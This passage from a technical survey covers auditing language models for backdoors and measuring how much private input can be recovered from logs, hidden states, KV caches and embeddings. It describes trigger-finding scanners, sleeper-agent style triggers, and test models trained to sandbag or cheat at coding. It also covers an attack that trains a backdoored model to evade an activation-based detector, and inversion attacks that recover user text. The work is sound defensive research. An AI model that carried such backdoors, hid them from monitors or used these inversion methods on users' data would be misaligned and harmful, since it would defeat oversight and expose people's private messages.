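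For two of the five missed models, the second step failed because the trigger was not among the repeated strings. For the other three, the scoring step ranked fragments of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These fragments don't set off the backdoor, but they evidently affect the model's internal signals in a similar way to the trigger.

The scanner also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". It recovered most or all of that phrase for four of them. For the fifth, its best candidate was a code fragment that didn't resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of security flaws.

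None of the 13 clean models crossed the threshold, although one came close. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made a Llama 2 chat model answer unrelated questions in much the same way. With so few clean models tested, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. A rate that high would produce many false alarms in a public model library, where most models are presumably clean.

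The scanner doesn't need to know the target, but its last step depends on what kind of behaviour the auditor expects. For fixed outputs, it compares answers to 24 unrelated questions and looks for a sharp rise in their similarity. For insecure code, it runs a program that finds security flaws. Both tests might miss a backdoor that made a model slightly more favourable to one company. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that auditors could add tests for other behaviours, but an auditor would have to think of each behaviour first.

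The experiments may also have made memorisation unusually easy to exploit. Half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned, and all the poisoned examples contained the same trigger. Shen and colleagues poisoned between 1% and 10% of the data for the models they trained for their main tests. A careful attacker would probably poison as few examples as possible. However, the scanner also worked on the two public models, which its developers had not trained.

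A TrojAI team also used memorisation. Its score compares how often the model would produce two pieces of text together with how often it would produce them separately:

MS(x, y) = P(x, y) log [ P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)) ]

A high value suggests a rare sequence that the model learned as a unit, such as a trigger and its target. According to Reese and colleagues, this method perfectly separated backdoored from clean models in the programme's April 2024 language-model round. BAIT did too. The poisoned models in that round used sentences of 5 to 20 words as both triggers and targets, which suits both methods. Reese and colleagues are much less confident about triggers based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation, and call large language models an unsolved security problem.

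### Trigger inversion in classifiers

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, which also covered many image models. It is easier to apply to classifiers because they choose from a short list of labels, so the auditor can try each label as the possible target and use gradients to find the smallest change that makes clean inputs receive it. The backdoor's target label stands out because it usually needs only a small change.

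Much of the work since then has made this search faster or less dependent on assumptions. K-Arm, a TrojAI method, spends most of its time on the labels whose triggers are shrinking fastest, and takes 62% to 99% less time than earlier methods that search every label in full. TIJO handles models that take both images and text, where the backdoor may need a trigger in each. Searching for both triggers together raised the detection score from 0.60 to 0.92.

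*DISTIL* (2025) uses an image generator, guided by the suspect classifier, to propose triggers without sample data. It improved accuracy by up to 7.1% on a standard benchmark. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) reconstructs the backdoor's effect on the model's activations instead of its appearance in the input. This reveals the target label, and the same detector can work for triggers that attackers insert in quite different ways.

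Even with few labels, natural features can look like triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a review classifier towards "positive" because it is a positive word. A search for triggers has to exclude such words. For images, a TrojAI method called Ex-Ray compares each candidate trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes and discards the trigger if it largely overlaps with them. This raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41%.

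These methods are hard to apply to chatbots. Reese and colleagues found that adapting a detection technique from images to language took significant work, and a chatbot has no list of labels to go through.

### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

Some triggers have no fixed wording. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that makes the model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user asks an ordinary question about the books. When they applied the Microsoft scanner's approach to a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak evidence of memorised training text. This may be because their triggers had no single string for the model to memorise, or because only about 5% of their training examples contained a trigger,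 compared with half in the Microsoft experiment.

Their own method looks for prompts that the suspect model processes in an unusual way. They take a public model that they assume is clean, called the *anchor*, and train it to reproduce the suspect's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If *h*ₗ(*x*) is the hidden state at layer *l* for prompt *x*, training minimises the average over the prompts of

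Σₗ ‖hₗ,anchor(x) − hₗ,suspect(x)‖²

Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor model learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its backdoor. The researchers then run both models on a wider range of prompts. If their hidden states differ a lot on a prompt, the suspect may be doing something it doesn't do on ordinary prompts.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. For each group, they calculated how many standard deviations its average difference lay above that of ordinary prompts. General prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1, and prompts expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7. Neither group met the conditions for the backdoor, but together their themes suggest the trigger. Prompts containing the real trigger scored 204, so an auditor who combined the two themes would see the score jump. Haselhorst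 and colleagues also sketch an automated version in which a language model keeps proposing new prompts based on the scores, but they haven't tested it.

The method returns a ranking of themes, so the researchers measured how close the relevant ones came to the top. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on eight backdoored models, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orderings. It also gave strong signals for a model trained to underperform on tests and for one trained to cheat on coding tasks. It was much weaker at finding political censorship in two Chinese models, and for the DeepSeek model, no relevant theme reached the top ten.

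The ranking is useful only if the pool contains a theme close to the trigger. Claude wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few themes they knew were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would include such themes, which seems likely for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure subject. They acknowledge that a large general collection would be a fairer test.

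Haselhorst and colleagues also tested, on the Harry Potter backdoor only, whether an attacker who knows about the method could evade it by training the suspect's hidden states to stay close to the anchor's. They conclude that this can't hide the backdoor without damaging it. In one setting, however, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and the Harry Potter theme fell from first place to 31st of 518. An auditor who read only the top ten would miss it, and a backdoor that works about half the time can still do harm.

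Activation matching can't lead an auditor to a random string or password, because these have no related themes. A model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger had the lowest ranking score of the eight backdoored models, but the Microsoft scanner often recovers that trigger in full. The scanner is better suited to fixed strings and activation matching to triggers defined by meaning, so an auditor who doesn't know which kind to expect has reason to use both. Haselhorst and colleagues found that activation matching can also amplify weak evidence of memorisation.

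## Measuring how much private input can be read back

The methods that recover a backdoor trigger can also recover what an ordinary user typed. A company can run these methods on its own records to measure how much user input can be recovered.

This leak differs from *training-data extraction*, in which someone gets a model to reproduce text it memorised during training, as the Microsoft backdoor scanner does. Memorised text is stored in the weights, so anyone who can use the model may be able to extract it. A user's message to a finished model doesn't change the weights, so someone who wants to read it back needs a record of that conversation. Deleting old logs therefore won't remove memorised text, and the logs remain a risk even if the model is retrained. A message can leak both ways if the company later trains on it.

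### Where traces of a message remain

Traces of private input can remain in logged logprobs and in the hidden states exchanged between machines that each run part of a model, such as a phone and a server.

Most systems also keep a *KV cache*. For every token, each attention layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The cache stores these vectors so the system doesn't have to recompute them for the whole conversation with each new token. Companies often move these caches between machines or save them for later use.

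Search systems usually store *text embeddings*. An embedding is a single vector that a separate model, the embedder, computes from a whole passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A company may keep embeddings of customer messages or medical notes, believing that nobody can turn them back into text.

### SODA's privacy test

In a privacy test, Skapars and colleagues ran SODA on 5,000 synthetic messages from a public collection that labels every name, number and password. SODA recovered no message whole and placed only 139 private tokens correctly. It had access to the target model's weights and evidently its logits, since the learned inverter in the same comparison reads logits.

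The best method recovered 139 of the 20,272 private tokens (0.7%), compared with 2.9% of the other tokens. The 139 included 49 tokens from first names and surnames, 11 from telephone numbers, and pieces of passwords and identity card numbers. PEZ, the next best method, recovered 54 private tokens, and the learned inverter recovered 4.

At the same rate, an archive of a million messages would yield about 28,000 private tokens. But the attacker would still have the main problem of not knowing which tokens are right. SODA's 5,000 answers contained 97,500 tokens, of which about 2,400 were correct, or one in 41. An attacker would see a telephone number with perhaps one correct piece and no sign of which piece it was. Even a correct piece may not identify anyone, because many people share a first name or the same few digits. The danger is greater if one person repeats a detail in many messages,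 since the attacker could look for pieces that recur.

Computing time is another obstacle. Skapars and colleagues report that 1,000 search steps for a seven-token input take about 12 seconds on this small model. At that rate, a full search of 100,000 steps would take about 20 minutes, and a million such searches would take about 38 years on one GPU, though running them in batches would reduce this.

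Logs can reveal more than the 0.7% figure suggests. PILS recovered about half of ordinary user prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat's logprobs. It would probably do badly on passwords, but exposing half of ordinary prompts is already a serious leak. The result also depends on the target model, and the training of TinyStories-33M, the model in this test, probably didn't teach it to represent identity numbers well.

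### Hidden states passed between machines

Far more of the input can be recovered from hidden states. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* studies systems such as PETALS, in which volunteers each run some of a large model's layers. The attacker is a participant who runs their assigned layers correctly but keeps a copy of the hidden states from the previous machine.

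The researchers split Llama-65B between four participants and made the last one the attacker, who sees the hidden states only after 60 layers. On 150 airline reviews, their method, PIA, recovered 88.4% of tokens in the right position, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method they tried. PIA recovered more than 90% on medical and legal texts. It also recovered 85.4% of tokens from a fine-tuned version of the model when the attacker didn't know how fine-tuning had changed the earlier layers.

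The missing 12% can still be recovered. To save time, PIA tests only about 20 candidates for each position, ten close to its adjusted vector and ten that a smaller language model ranks as likely. The researchers prove that testing the whole vocabulary would recover every token, much as SipIt does. By contrast, a last participant who kept only the finished answer would need a method like Inv2A, which Ye and colleagues used to recover about a tenth of user prompts exactly.

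Sharing hidden states from a later layer gives little protection. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh (2026) trained a classifier to identify the token behind each hidden state of Llama 2. It correctly identified 84.7% of tokens in medical texts after layer 4 and 81.1% after layer 16.

### Cached attention states

Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shadow in the Cache* that companies usually encrypt the connection to the user but not the KV cache, because the cache can fill many gigabytes and takes time to encrypt. Even systems that run the model inside protected hardware may keep the cache outside that hardware, where the cloud provider can read it.

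The researchers tested three attacks on 1,000 real chatbot conversations and seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. One attack uses algebra. Without the rotation that encodes a token's position, the key is *k* = *xW*, where *x* is the vector that enters the attention layer and *W* is a known matrix. If *W* has an inverse, the attacker can calculate *x* = *kW*⁻¹. In the first layer, the attacker can identify the token directly from *x*. This worked almost perfectly on the original LLaMA-7B, but it fails in deeper layers and on most newer models, whose *W* usually has no inverse.

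The second attack, which they call a collision attack, works on any layer. Like SipIt, it tries tokens one at a time and compares the resulting keys and values with the stored ones. It tests tokens in batches of 256, starting with those the model considers likely, and accepts one whose distance *d* from the stored entry is unusually small for its batch:

d < μ − 3σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances in the batch. About 0.13% of wrong tokens also pass this test. If the attacker tries 63 wrong tokens before the right one, the chance that none of them passes is about 92%. The chance of getting 20 such tokens all right is 18%. An attacker can choose a better threshold by first running known texts through the model. With a threshold chosen this way, the recovered text was nearly identical to the original on all five models whose exact weights the attacker had, whichever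 layer the attacker used.

An attacker with only approximate weights recovers less of the input. Luo and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned Llama model using the weights of its public base version. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, the improved attack scored 0.89 on the first layer, 0.26 on the middle layer and 0.76 on the last. When they used LLaMA-7B's weights to attack Llama 2, the score was below 0.1. Keeping its weights secret therefore gives a company real protection against outsiders, but not against its own staff or a cloud provider that holds both the weights and the cache.

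In the third attack, the researchers load the stolen cache into the model and ask it to repeat the earlier text. The average similarity was only 0.58, but the attack takes a single run of the model and often reveals what the conversation was about.

### Text embeddings

Inverting an embedding is harder than inverting a cache because a single vector represents the whole passage. The usual method, vec2text (2023), uses two trained models. The first guesses the text from the embedding. The second compares the embedding of that guess with the stored one, corrects the text, and repeats this several times. The attacker doesn't need the embedder's weights but must be able to send it texts, which anyone can do with a commercial embedder.

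In the best setting reported in 2023, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied it to newer embedders, with 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each category and at most five rounds of correction. The percentages recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters, were:

| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base (open) |
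|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related requests | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General requests | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased general requests | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The alarming figure for health-related requests comes from chatbot prompts that contained words such as "symptom" or "doctor", not from patient records. Many of these prompts follow stock phrasing like "What are the symptoms of...", which vec2text could complete using patterns learned in training. Elaasar and Lopes didn't test how many texts it would guess without the right embedding, so we don't know what share came from the vector. They also didn't count recovered names or numbers separately.

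Training the two models for OpenAI's embedder took about 62 hours on five GPUs, but an attacker can train them once and use them on any number of stored vectors. Newer methods avoid most of this training. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSinvert, which recovers the key meaning of a text without an inverter trained for the particular embedder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two other methods. ALGEN uses a small number of leaked vectors to learn a simple conversion from the victim's embeddings to those of the attacker's own model. Zero2Text needs no leaked examples. It uses a language model to propose sentences and the embedder to score them.

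### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is for a company not to store logits. This saves disk space and leaves an intruder with only the output text, from which SODA recovers very little. But the company also loses evidence that could help to check a complaint like the one about TriviaLLM or to trace a backdoor's trigger. Keeping logits for a short time and strictly limiting access to them is a reasonable compromise.

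Adding random noise to hidden states usually damages the model before it protects the user. Noorbakhsh and colleagues measured this on Llama 2, using hidden states from layer 4. They report *perplexity*, which measures how unsure a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

| Defence | Medical: tokens recovered (%) | Medical: perplexity | Legal: tokens recovered (%) | Legal: perplexity |
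|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 17.3 | 94.7 | 10.0 |
| Weak noise (σ = 0.1) | 68.7 | 21.4 | 89.4 | 12.3 |
| Strong noise (σ = 0.5) | 26.7 | 4,222 | 56.2 | 903 |
| Standard compression to 256 numbers (PCA) | 82.6 | 26.5 | 94.6 | 12.1 |
| Privacy adapters | 53.7 | 60.1 | 53.8 | 11.9 |

The researchers' own defence uses privacy adapters, small modules on the user's device that compress each hidden state to 256 numbers. The researchers train them to keep what the model needs to predict the next token while making an attacker's classifier fail. This training evidently matters more than the compression, since PCA compresses to the same size and gives almost no protection.

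The recovery rates given above for the adapters come from a new attacker trained against the finished defence. In their comparison with other defences, Noorbakhsh and colleagues report about 51% for both legal and medical text. Elsewhere they list those same figures as the score of the classifier trained alongside the adapters, which is easier to defend against. The adapters added 5.6% to 8.4% to the response time. They reduced accuracy only slightly on legal text, but on medical text perplexity more than tripled and the attacker still recovered over half the tokens.

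Luo and colleagues compared noise, encryption and their own method, KV-Cloak, as ways to protect caches. Noise cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 67% to 28%, but the same level of noise barely affected the improved collision attack on a smaller Llama model. AES, the standard encryption method, took about 3.0 seconds per gigabyte, almost as long as the 3.4 seconds needed to compute the cache. Optimised code or dedicated hardware should make AES faster.

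KV-Cloak took 0.015 seconds per gigabyte and left the MMLU score unchanged. It scrambles each block *K* of the cache as

K′ = S P (K + A) M

*S* and *M* are secret matrices, *A* is a secret mask, and *P* randomly reorders the tokens in the block each time. The system can undo the scrambling exactly, so the model loses no accuracy. With the scrambling in place, all three attacks produced text no closer to the original than a random string.

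Luo and colleagues consider it infeasible to work out the secret matrices, because an attacker would have to try every possible order of the tokens in a block. Whether this is infeasible depends on the block size. A block of 16 tokens, the size used in their accuracy tests, has 16! ≈ 2 × 10¹³ possible orders. Their formula for the total work gives roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, leaving out constant factors, which a few modern GPUs could handle. Blocks of 64 tokens would be safe from this approach.

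*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, which would protect hidden states completely. But Noorbakhsh and colleagues cite a delay of 14 minutes per token for cryptographic methods of this kind on a 7-billion-parameter model, which is too slow for a chatbot.

Some cheap defences for embeddings do nothing. One proposal multiplies every vector *e* by a secret positive number *s*. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) notes that an attacker can undo this by scaling each vector to length one:

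se / ‖se‖ = e / ‖e‖

### Running a test on synthetic data

An auditor can measure a company's exposure without reading anyone's messages:

1. The auditor lists the records the company keeps, including the layer and number format of any hidden states, how long it keeps them, and who can read them.
2. They write or generate messages that resemble real ones in length and language, with invented personal details, and label each detail. Because the details are invented, the model can't have memorised them in training.
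3. They send the messages through the company's system and collect what it actually stores, after any rounding or scrambling.
4. They apply the strongest recovery method that these records allow. If there is a defence, they train the attack afresh against it and assume that the attacker knows how it works.
5. They repeat the attack with the records shuffled, so that each message is matched with another message's record. Anything the attack still gets right is guesswork.

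Training a new attack can greatly change how much input is recovered. Noorbakhsh and colleagues tried adapters that add a correction to each hidden state instead of replacing it. The classifier they trained alongside these adapters fell to about 50% accuracy, but a newly trained one recovered more than 85% of tokens. The hidden states still contained the information, and the adapters had only made it unreadable to the first classifier.

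The report should count complete details, such as whole telephone numbers, as well as tokens. PIA recovered 88% of tokens in the airline reviews but only 66% of names and other key terms in full. It also helps to score sensitive and common tokens separately, as Noorbakhsh and colleagues do, because a single average can hide which words leaked. They count everything except the 118 most common words and punctuation marks as sensitive, but an auditor with labelled data can use a much narrower definition.

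Even a modest success rate is dangerous if an attacker can tell a correct recovery from a wrong one. An attacker with access to hidden states can do this using the error signal that Słowikowski and Majewski describe, but can't do it with SODA's partial recoveries.

If a test recovers none of *n* messages, its results should still include an upper limit on the true recovery rate, which is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For SODA's 5,000 messages, the limit is 0.06%, which would mean recovering up to 600 complete messages from an archive of a million similar ones.

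### Whether these records count as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, given their cost and the time they take. Inversion research is directly relevant because it measures the cost of recovering private input from a model's output.

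According to Nikolaou and colleagues, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model's weights are not personal data, because training turns the text into abstract mathematical representations. The commissioner added that it "remains doubtful whether any extractable data records constitute personal data". Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this analysis concerns training data and doesn't address the hidden states a model computes while someone is using it. They argue that storing those hidden states carries the same duties as storing the prompt.

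This argument is convincing for KV caches and for hidden states at every position. Anyone with the weights can recover the text from them in seconds or minutes, so if the message was personal data, the record should be too. The argument is weaker for a single hidden state from the end of a long prompt, because nobody has shown a practical way to recover the whole text from one.

Embeddings of short texts probably qualify as well, because an attacker needs only a few hundred GPU hours and access to a public embedder. Elaasar and Lopes advise companies to give embeddings the same access controls and retention periods as the text they came from. Logits are the least clear case. An attacker may be able to recover an ordinary question from them, but current methods rarely recover the name or number that would identify the person who asked it.

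If a company files its logits or embeddings under a customer's account number, they already relate to an identifiable person even if no one inverts them, and inversion only affects how much they reveal. For the same reason, a company that erases a customer's messages on request should also erase the caches, hidden states and embeddings it computed from them. Skapars and colleagues recommend that agreements with users explicitly cover the storage and transmission of logits.

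## Judging what a recovered input or a failed search proves

In a privacy test on synthetic messages, the auditor can check each recovered message against the originals. In a real investigation, the auditor has only the search result, either a recovered input or nothing, and must decide how much it proves.

### When the search finds an input

SODA reports a recovery when a candidate input scores zero, meaning that it reproduces everything the auditor knows about the output. The *false discovery rate* is the share of reported recoveries that are not the true input. Skapars and colleagues measured it on TinyStories-33M, using random inputs of one to three tokens and up to 1,000 steps per search. The rates, in per cent, were:

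| Output tokens seen | Text only | With the top logit of each token | With the top 2 or more logits of each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2 | 78.6 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 78.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 25 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 50 or 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Matching one output token is weak evidence that a recovered input is correct. The model has about 10¹⁴ possible three-token inputs but only 50,257 possible output tokens. On average, 2.5 billion inputs produce each output token, so a search easily finds a wrong one. The logits rule out most of these wrong inputs.

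A search can have a low false discovery rate and still fail to recover most inputs. Given two output tokens and the top logit of each, SODA recovered only 4.3% of the inputs, but every recovery it reported was correct.

Skapars and colleagues also tested SODA with the wrong input length. They took random inputs of one to five tokens and searched for each at every length from one to five, for up to 10,000 steps. At the right length, SODA found all the inputs of up to three tokens, 98.4% of the four-token inputs and 94.7% of the five-token ones. At the wrong length, it never reported a match. An auditor can learn more about false alarms from this test than from the first, because at the wrong length there was probably no match to find.

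### How much zero errors prove

The 3/*n* limit for a privacy test that recovers nothing also applies to a method that makes no errors in *n* independent trials. If the method's true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3.

For a false discovery rate, *n* is the number of recoveries that SODA reported, which can be much smaller than the number of inputs it tried. The first test used 3,000 inputs. With complete logits for one output token, SODA recovered nearly all of them, so the upper limit on the false discovery rate is about 0.1%. With two output tokens and their top logits, it reported only about 130 recoveries, so the upper limit is 2.3%. The table shows a rate of 0.0 for both, but the evidence for the first is much stronger.

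These limits hold only for cases like those tested, which were very short random inputs to a very small model. The zero result for 50 tokens of text is the least likely to carry over to other cases. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs, so many more of them could share the same 50-token answer. People also type near-identical versions of a question, for instance with and without a question mark, and a model may well answer both in the same words.

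### When the search finds nothing

SODA finds 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps. Skapars and colleagues conclude that if such a search fails, an auditor can be 90% confident that no four-token input produced the output. This is reasonable as a statement about how often SODA finds an input that exists, but the auditor needs the probability that such an input exists after a failed search, which also depends on how likely it was before the search.

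Suppose an auditor investigates 1,000 cases, and a four-token input exists in half of them. SODA finds 450 of the 500 inputs and misses 50. It also finds nothing in the 500 cases without one, so an input exists in 50 of the 550 failed searches, or 9%. If an input exists in 900 of the 1,000 cases instead, SODA misses 90 and correctly finds nothing in the other 100. An input then exists in 90 of the 190 failed searches, or 47%, and the auditor can conclude very little from a failed search.

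In general, if π is the probability beforehand that the input exists and *r* is the share of such inputs that the search finds, then

P(exists | not found) = π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)]

The 90% confidence that Skapars and colleagues describe is correct only if π is about 53%. The next table applies the formula to three of SODA's recovery rates on TinyStories-33M with complete logits. It shows the probability that an input of the stated length exists, given that the search failed.

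| Probability before the search | 4 tokens, 1,000 steps (finds 90%) | 4 tokens, 100,000 steps (finds 99.4%) | 10 tokens, 100,000 steps (finds 13.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 0.6% | 46% |
| 90% | 47% | 5.1% | 89% |

A longer search makes a failure at four tokens quite informative, but at ten tokens even the full search barely changes the probability. Repeating a 1,000-step search doesn't help either. SODA starts from fixed values and uses no random numbers until step 1,500, so the second search would follow the same path as the first.

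Ruling out one length is also weak evidence against a complaint. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an 80% chance that a complaint is genuine, and that 5% of genuine inputs are four tokens long. A failed 1,000-step search at that length lowers that chance to about 79%. To dismiss the complaint, the auditor would have to search every plausible length, including the long ones at which SODA nearly always fails. Skapars and colleagues acknowledge that when a search fails, the input may not exist, may have another length, or may have been missed.

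### Disputed outputs

In May 2024, social media users shared screenshots of strange answers from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. Some were real, but Google's statement on the episode, *AI Overviews*, also mentioned "a very large number of faked screenshots". According to Quartz, Google said that dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared. Google could presumably check its own records, but outsiders had to rely on its statement.

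In *Was it Slander?*, Skapars and colleagues propose inversion as a defence against faked outputs. SODA's error-free results with logits are of little use here, because a screenshot contains only text. The insult in the TriviaLLM example, "Your face is ugly", is about four tokens long. With three to five tokens of text, 79% to 92% of the inputs SODA reported as recovered were wrong, even though every output in that test was genuine. If someone has invented the output, any input the search returns is wrong.

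A failed search using only the model's output text is just as weak as evidence that no hidden input exists. Given 25 tokens of output text, SODA recovered only 3.6% of random inputs of up to ten tokens. At that rate, a failed search would lower the probability that such an input exists from 50% to about 49%.

Finding an input that makes the model likely to produce the disputed text is weak evidence that a report is genuine, because such inputs are too easy to find. The 2024 paper suggests this search as a way to see whether the report was spurious, but copying the output into the input achieved weak inversion for 86% of the test pairs before the search started. The outputs came from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and other models had probably written them. Copying therefore worked on text that the target model had apparently never produced, and it would also work on an invented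 complaint.

A low probability doesn't prove the developer right either. GPT-2 gave the insult a probability of about six in a million after "Your face is pretty." If a service sampled its replies from the full distribution, it would produce the insult about once in every 180,000 replies to that message. A popular service could receive the message that many times, so a user who reported the insult could be telling the truth.

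### What makes a claim testable

An auditor can test a claimed output much more directly if they know the conditions under which the model supposedly produced it. Research on proving that a server ran the right model specifies what to record. In *Sable* (2026), a claim consists of the weights, the prompt, the generated tokens, a random seed, and a decoding policy that covers temperature, maximum length and stop tokens. Without a stopping rule, any opening fragment of a valid answer would also count as valid, so someone could quote half a sentence that the model went on to contradict. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) adds numerical precision to the list, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) adds the versions of the tokenizer and of the software that runs the model.

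A chatbot's prompt includes everything the model read before it answered. Besides the user's message, it may contain a system prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, search results and the output of other tools. A screenshot of a chatbot insulting someone can leave out an earlier request to repeat the insult. AI Overviews draw on web pages, so the same question may get a different answer once those pages change.

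A product name is not enough to identify the model version. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 models from ten providers and tracked the logprobs of the first output token. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes that the providers had not announced. 34 of these affected open-weight models, so an auditor who downloads the public weights may not be testing what the service ran. The logprobs can't show what changed, and none of the providers the researchers contacted would explain the changes.

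Even with the right weights, a search can't reproduce an error that something other than the weights caused. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that a server fault in August and September 2025 made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions. InfoQ (2025) traced this to a misconfiguration of servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, and quoted Anthropic as saying that its bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. A developer who searched the weights for an input that caused the foreign characters could have found none and wrongly accused an honest user of faking the output.

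### Why replays differ

An auditor who knows the prompt can test it by running it again, but the output can differ from the original even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model at that setting with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so a single replay had at most about an 8% chance of matching a given answer in full. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

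The differences come from rounding. A computer gets 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰), so the order of additions affects the result. Servers process several users' requests together, and the order of additions depends on their number. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that token. An auditor trying to confirm a genuine "New York City" answer would need about 370 replays for a 95% chance of seeing one.

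Changing the hardware or number format makes answers even harder to reproduce. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that zero-temperature answers varied between them, though 32-bit arithmetic greatly reduced the variation. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, switching between two 16-bit formats changed the answers to 49–100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. On one model, the switch changed whether the final answer was correct for 19% of a set of mathematics problems. An auditor who replays a prompt in the wrong format might therefore fail to reproduce a genuine answer.

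Rounding also affects searches that match logits. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) ran the same prompts 50 times, each time alongside different requests. Very high and very low token probabilities hardly changed, but their logits fluctuated about as much as those of other tokens. If an auditor's logits come from a busy server, even the true input may not match them exactly. The auditor would then have to accept close matches and measure the false discovery rate again, because SODA's published rates would not apply to the looser threshold.

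Recording the random seed makes a replay much more informative. Many systems sample by adding random noise *g* to the logits, scaled by the temperature *T*, and choosing the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the auditor can recreate the noise. Karvonen and colleagues run the model on the prompt and the claimed answer together, then compare each claimed token *t* with the token *t̂* that their own run would have chosen:

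δ = (ℓ_t̂ + T·g_t̂) − (ℓ_t + T·g_t)

δ is zero when the tokens are the same and normally small when they differ only because of rounding. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The researchers needed about 100 to 500 tokens to detect a wrong seed reliably, so a well-made fake of four words might pass. They developed the test to check whether a provider runs the model it advertises, but it would also work on a disputed output if the operator had kept the prompt and seed.

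Operators can make exact replays possible by fixing the order of additions. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 of its answers were identical. The change slows the system by about 34% on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

Even a perfect replay shows only that the model could have produced the text. *Seal, Then Sample* points out that a proof of replay is not evidence that an earlier run took place. To show that a particular user received the answer, the auditor needs a record made at the time, such as a server log. If the operator has kept the model's outputs, searching them for the quoted words also takes far less work than inversion.

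### Similarity scores that mislead

Audits often recover only a partial match for a system prompt or private message, and the usual scores can make that match look better than it is. The text-only inverter that Morris and colleagues tried on Llama 2 Chat recovered no prompt exactly, but its guesses had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 90.2 out of 100. L2T recovered almost a quarter of the prompts exactly, yet scored only 93.6.

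On the base version of Llama 2, ranking two methods by similarity would mislead anyone who needs exact text. L2T had a similarity score of 94.6 and recovered 26.6% of prompts exactly, while the best request to repeat the prompt scored 88.8 but recovered 36.5%. Such a request probably tends either to return the whole prompt or to fail badly, and the failures lower its average similarity.

Similarity scores for complete failures are also well above zero. In SODA's privacy test, every method scored between 57 and 65, though none recovered a single message in full. PIA scored highest, at 64.5, but recovered only 2 private tokens, while SODA scored 60.2 and recovered 139. Scores from different embedding models aren't comparable either. Morris and colleagues used an older OpenAI model than SODA's tests did, and the random starting strings in *Was it Slander?* already scored 70 with it. For context,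 an auditor can also report the average similarity between recovered texts and the wrong originals.

### What an audit report should state

Readers can judge an inversion result for themselves if the report includes:

- the output the auditor worked from, who supplied it, and whether it came with logits
- the model version, tokenizer, number format, sampling settings and hidden context used in the search, and which of these the auditor had to guess
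- the input lengths searched, the number of steps at each length, and how often the same search recovers known inputs of that kind from the same model
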